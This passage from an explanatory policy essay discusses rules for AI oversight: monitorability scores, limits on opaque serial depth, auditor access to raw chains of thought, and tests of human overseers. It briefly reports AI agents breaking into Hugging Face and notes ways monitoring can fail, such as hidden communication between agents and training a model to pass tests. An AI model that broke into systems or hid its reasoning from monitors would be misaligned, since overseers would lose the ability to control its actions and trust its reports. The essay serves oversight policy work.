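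A monitor may also score well but not be switched on. OpenAI said that its monitoring system would probably have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face if it had been running at the time. Davies and Bearman exclude from their framework the question of whether monitors cover all relevant activity, but a disclosure rule should probably require this information, since it is easy to report.

Even honest disclosure may change little. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was much harder to monitor than its predecessors, and released it despite heavy criticism. Davies and Bearman accept that pressure on a company's reputation may not be enough.

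A minimum score would force a decision, but somebody would have to choose the threshold, and researchers have not settled how much monitorability is enough. Meeting it could also be expensive. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, but needs more computing power. If, for example, the large model writes 1,000 tokens for a job at £10 per million and the small one writes 4,000 at £4 per million, the job costs 1.6p instead of 1p, a monitorability tax of 60%. Few companies would pay that voluntarily if their competitors did not.

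A fixed threshold would also become harder to meet if models become less monitorable as they scale, as OpenAI expects. That is partly the purpose of a threshold, but a developer whose new model scored just below it would have a strong reason to train the model to pass the test, with the risks of training on a signal. A regulator could reduce this risk by keeping the test cases secret and changing them for each model.

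### Limits on hidden reasoning

A rule could limit a model's design instead of scoring its reasoning. It could cap opaque serial depth, which measures how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would have developers report this figure, perhaps as a multiple of the depth of a model whose design is public. An outsider could then understand "twice as deep" without learning how the developer had built its model.

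The outsider verifying the figure might not need to see the design either. Redwood suggests that interviewing employees could be enough, if they can also report false statements to the verifier. Redwood's proposal would include internal models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, partly because abandoning a design costs less before a developer has invested heavily in it.

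Redwood proposes reporting and a published company policy rather than a legal limit. A limit could use the same measurement, but its main weakness is that it could miss large gains in what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra can do far more this way than GPT-4, yet it is at most twice as deep if OpenAI's figure is right. In that case, a limit of three times GPT-4's depth would have allowed it.

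Redwood's alternative is to measure how much a change in design or training improves a model's abilities without written reasoning, and compare that with how much it improves the model's abilities overall. Suppose that abilities without written reasoning have usually risen by one point for every two points of overall improvement. A new design that raises both by two points would stand out, even if its depth had hardly changed. Depth can also miss hidden communication, because agents that pass internal data directly to each other may add very little depth.

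### Raw reasoning for auditors and users

Access for auditors would make the other disclosures much easier to trust, because outsiders can't reproduce scores for a chain of thought they haven't seen. Developers have legitimate reasons to resist, because access creates a risk of distillation and the reasoning sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman would therefore restrict access to governments, accredited researchers and other qualified outsiders. Several developers set a precedent in early 2026, when they gave the evaluator METR raw chains of thought from internal models in a pilot assessment.

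An access rule can still produce very little scrutiny. Under the EU code, a developer can go ahead without outside evaluation if it searched early and failed to find a qualified evaluator, an exception that ALLAI criticises. Scrutiny also depends on how much time evaluators have. The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, whereas the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site to examine a single incident. A general audit might well need longer.

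Of the five rules, a requirement to show reasoning to users is the easiest to comply with on paper without achieving its purpose. *Beyond Training* (2026), which assesses ways to govern models while they are in use, reports that companies differ widely in what reasoning they show. OpenAI gives users only summaries, while Google displays the full text in one of its consoles but not to software that calls the model directly.

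A law that required "reasoning" without defining it might allow all of these. A law that required the raw text would create the pressure that people who want to protect chains of thought fear most. The benefit applicant would probably learn more from hearing which changes to her claim would have led to a different decision.

### Testing the overseers

All of these rules depend on somebody noticing a problem and acting on it. Langer and colleagues describe two ways to check whether human oversight under Article 14 is effective. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has adequate training, has learned about the tendency to trust AI too much, and has a stop button. Or researchers could give overseers a system that makes mistakes and measure how often they detect and correct those mistakes.

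A checklist is inexpensive to use, and a company can know in advance whether it will pass. But passing does not show that the oversight works. The Volvo drivers who crashed while looking at an obstacle had been told to supervise and could brake at any time. A hospital could likewise satisfy a requirement to provide heatmaps, even if they did little to protect its clinicians from biased advice.

The benefits department could test its officials by adding 40 claims on which the system is known to be wrong to their ordinary work. It would count how many of the errors they caught and how many sound recommendations they wrongly overruled. It should not tell them which week the test is in, because they may be more careful if they know. It would also have to stop the planted decisions from reaching real applicants.

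Such a test is harder to treat as a formality, but it can be expensive and imprecise. If the officials caught 30 of the 40 errors, the 95% interval for their true detection rate would run from about 60% to 86%. A department that needed a more precise estimate would have to plant more errors, and might have to repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues add that the results may not transfer to other settings, and that designing and interpreting the studies takes expertise in psychology. Some requirements, such as fairness, also have no agreed right answer to test against.

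One proposal is to combine checklists with empirical tests, for example by running a test only when a checklist gives an unclear result. That would save money, but it would miss organisations that pass the checklist and still oversee their systems badly. For decisions as serious as refusing benefits, also testing a random sample of the departments that pass would be safer. A supplier that sells the same system to fifty departments could pay for one large study of its explanations and warnings, and each department could then run a smaller test with its own officials.
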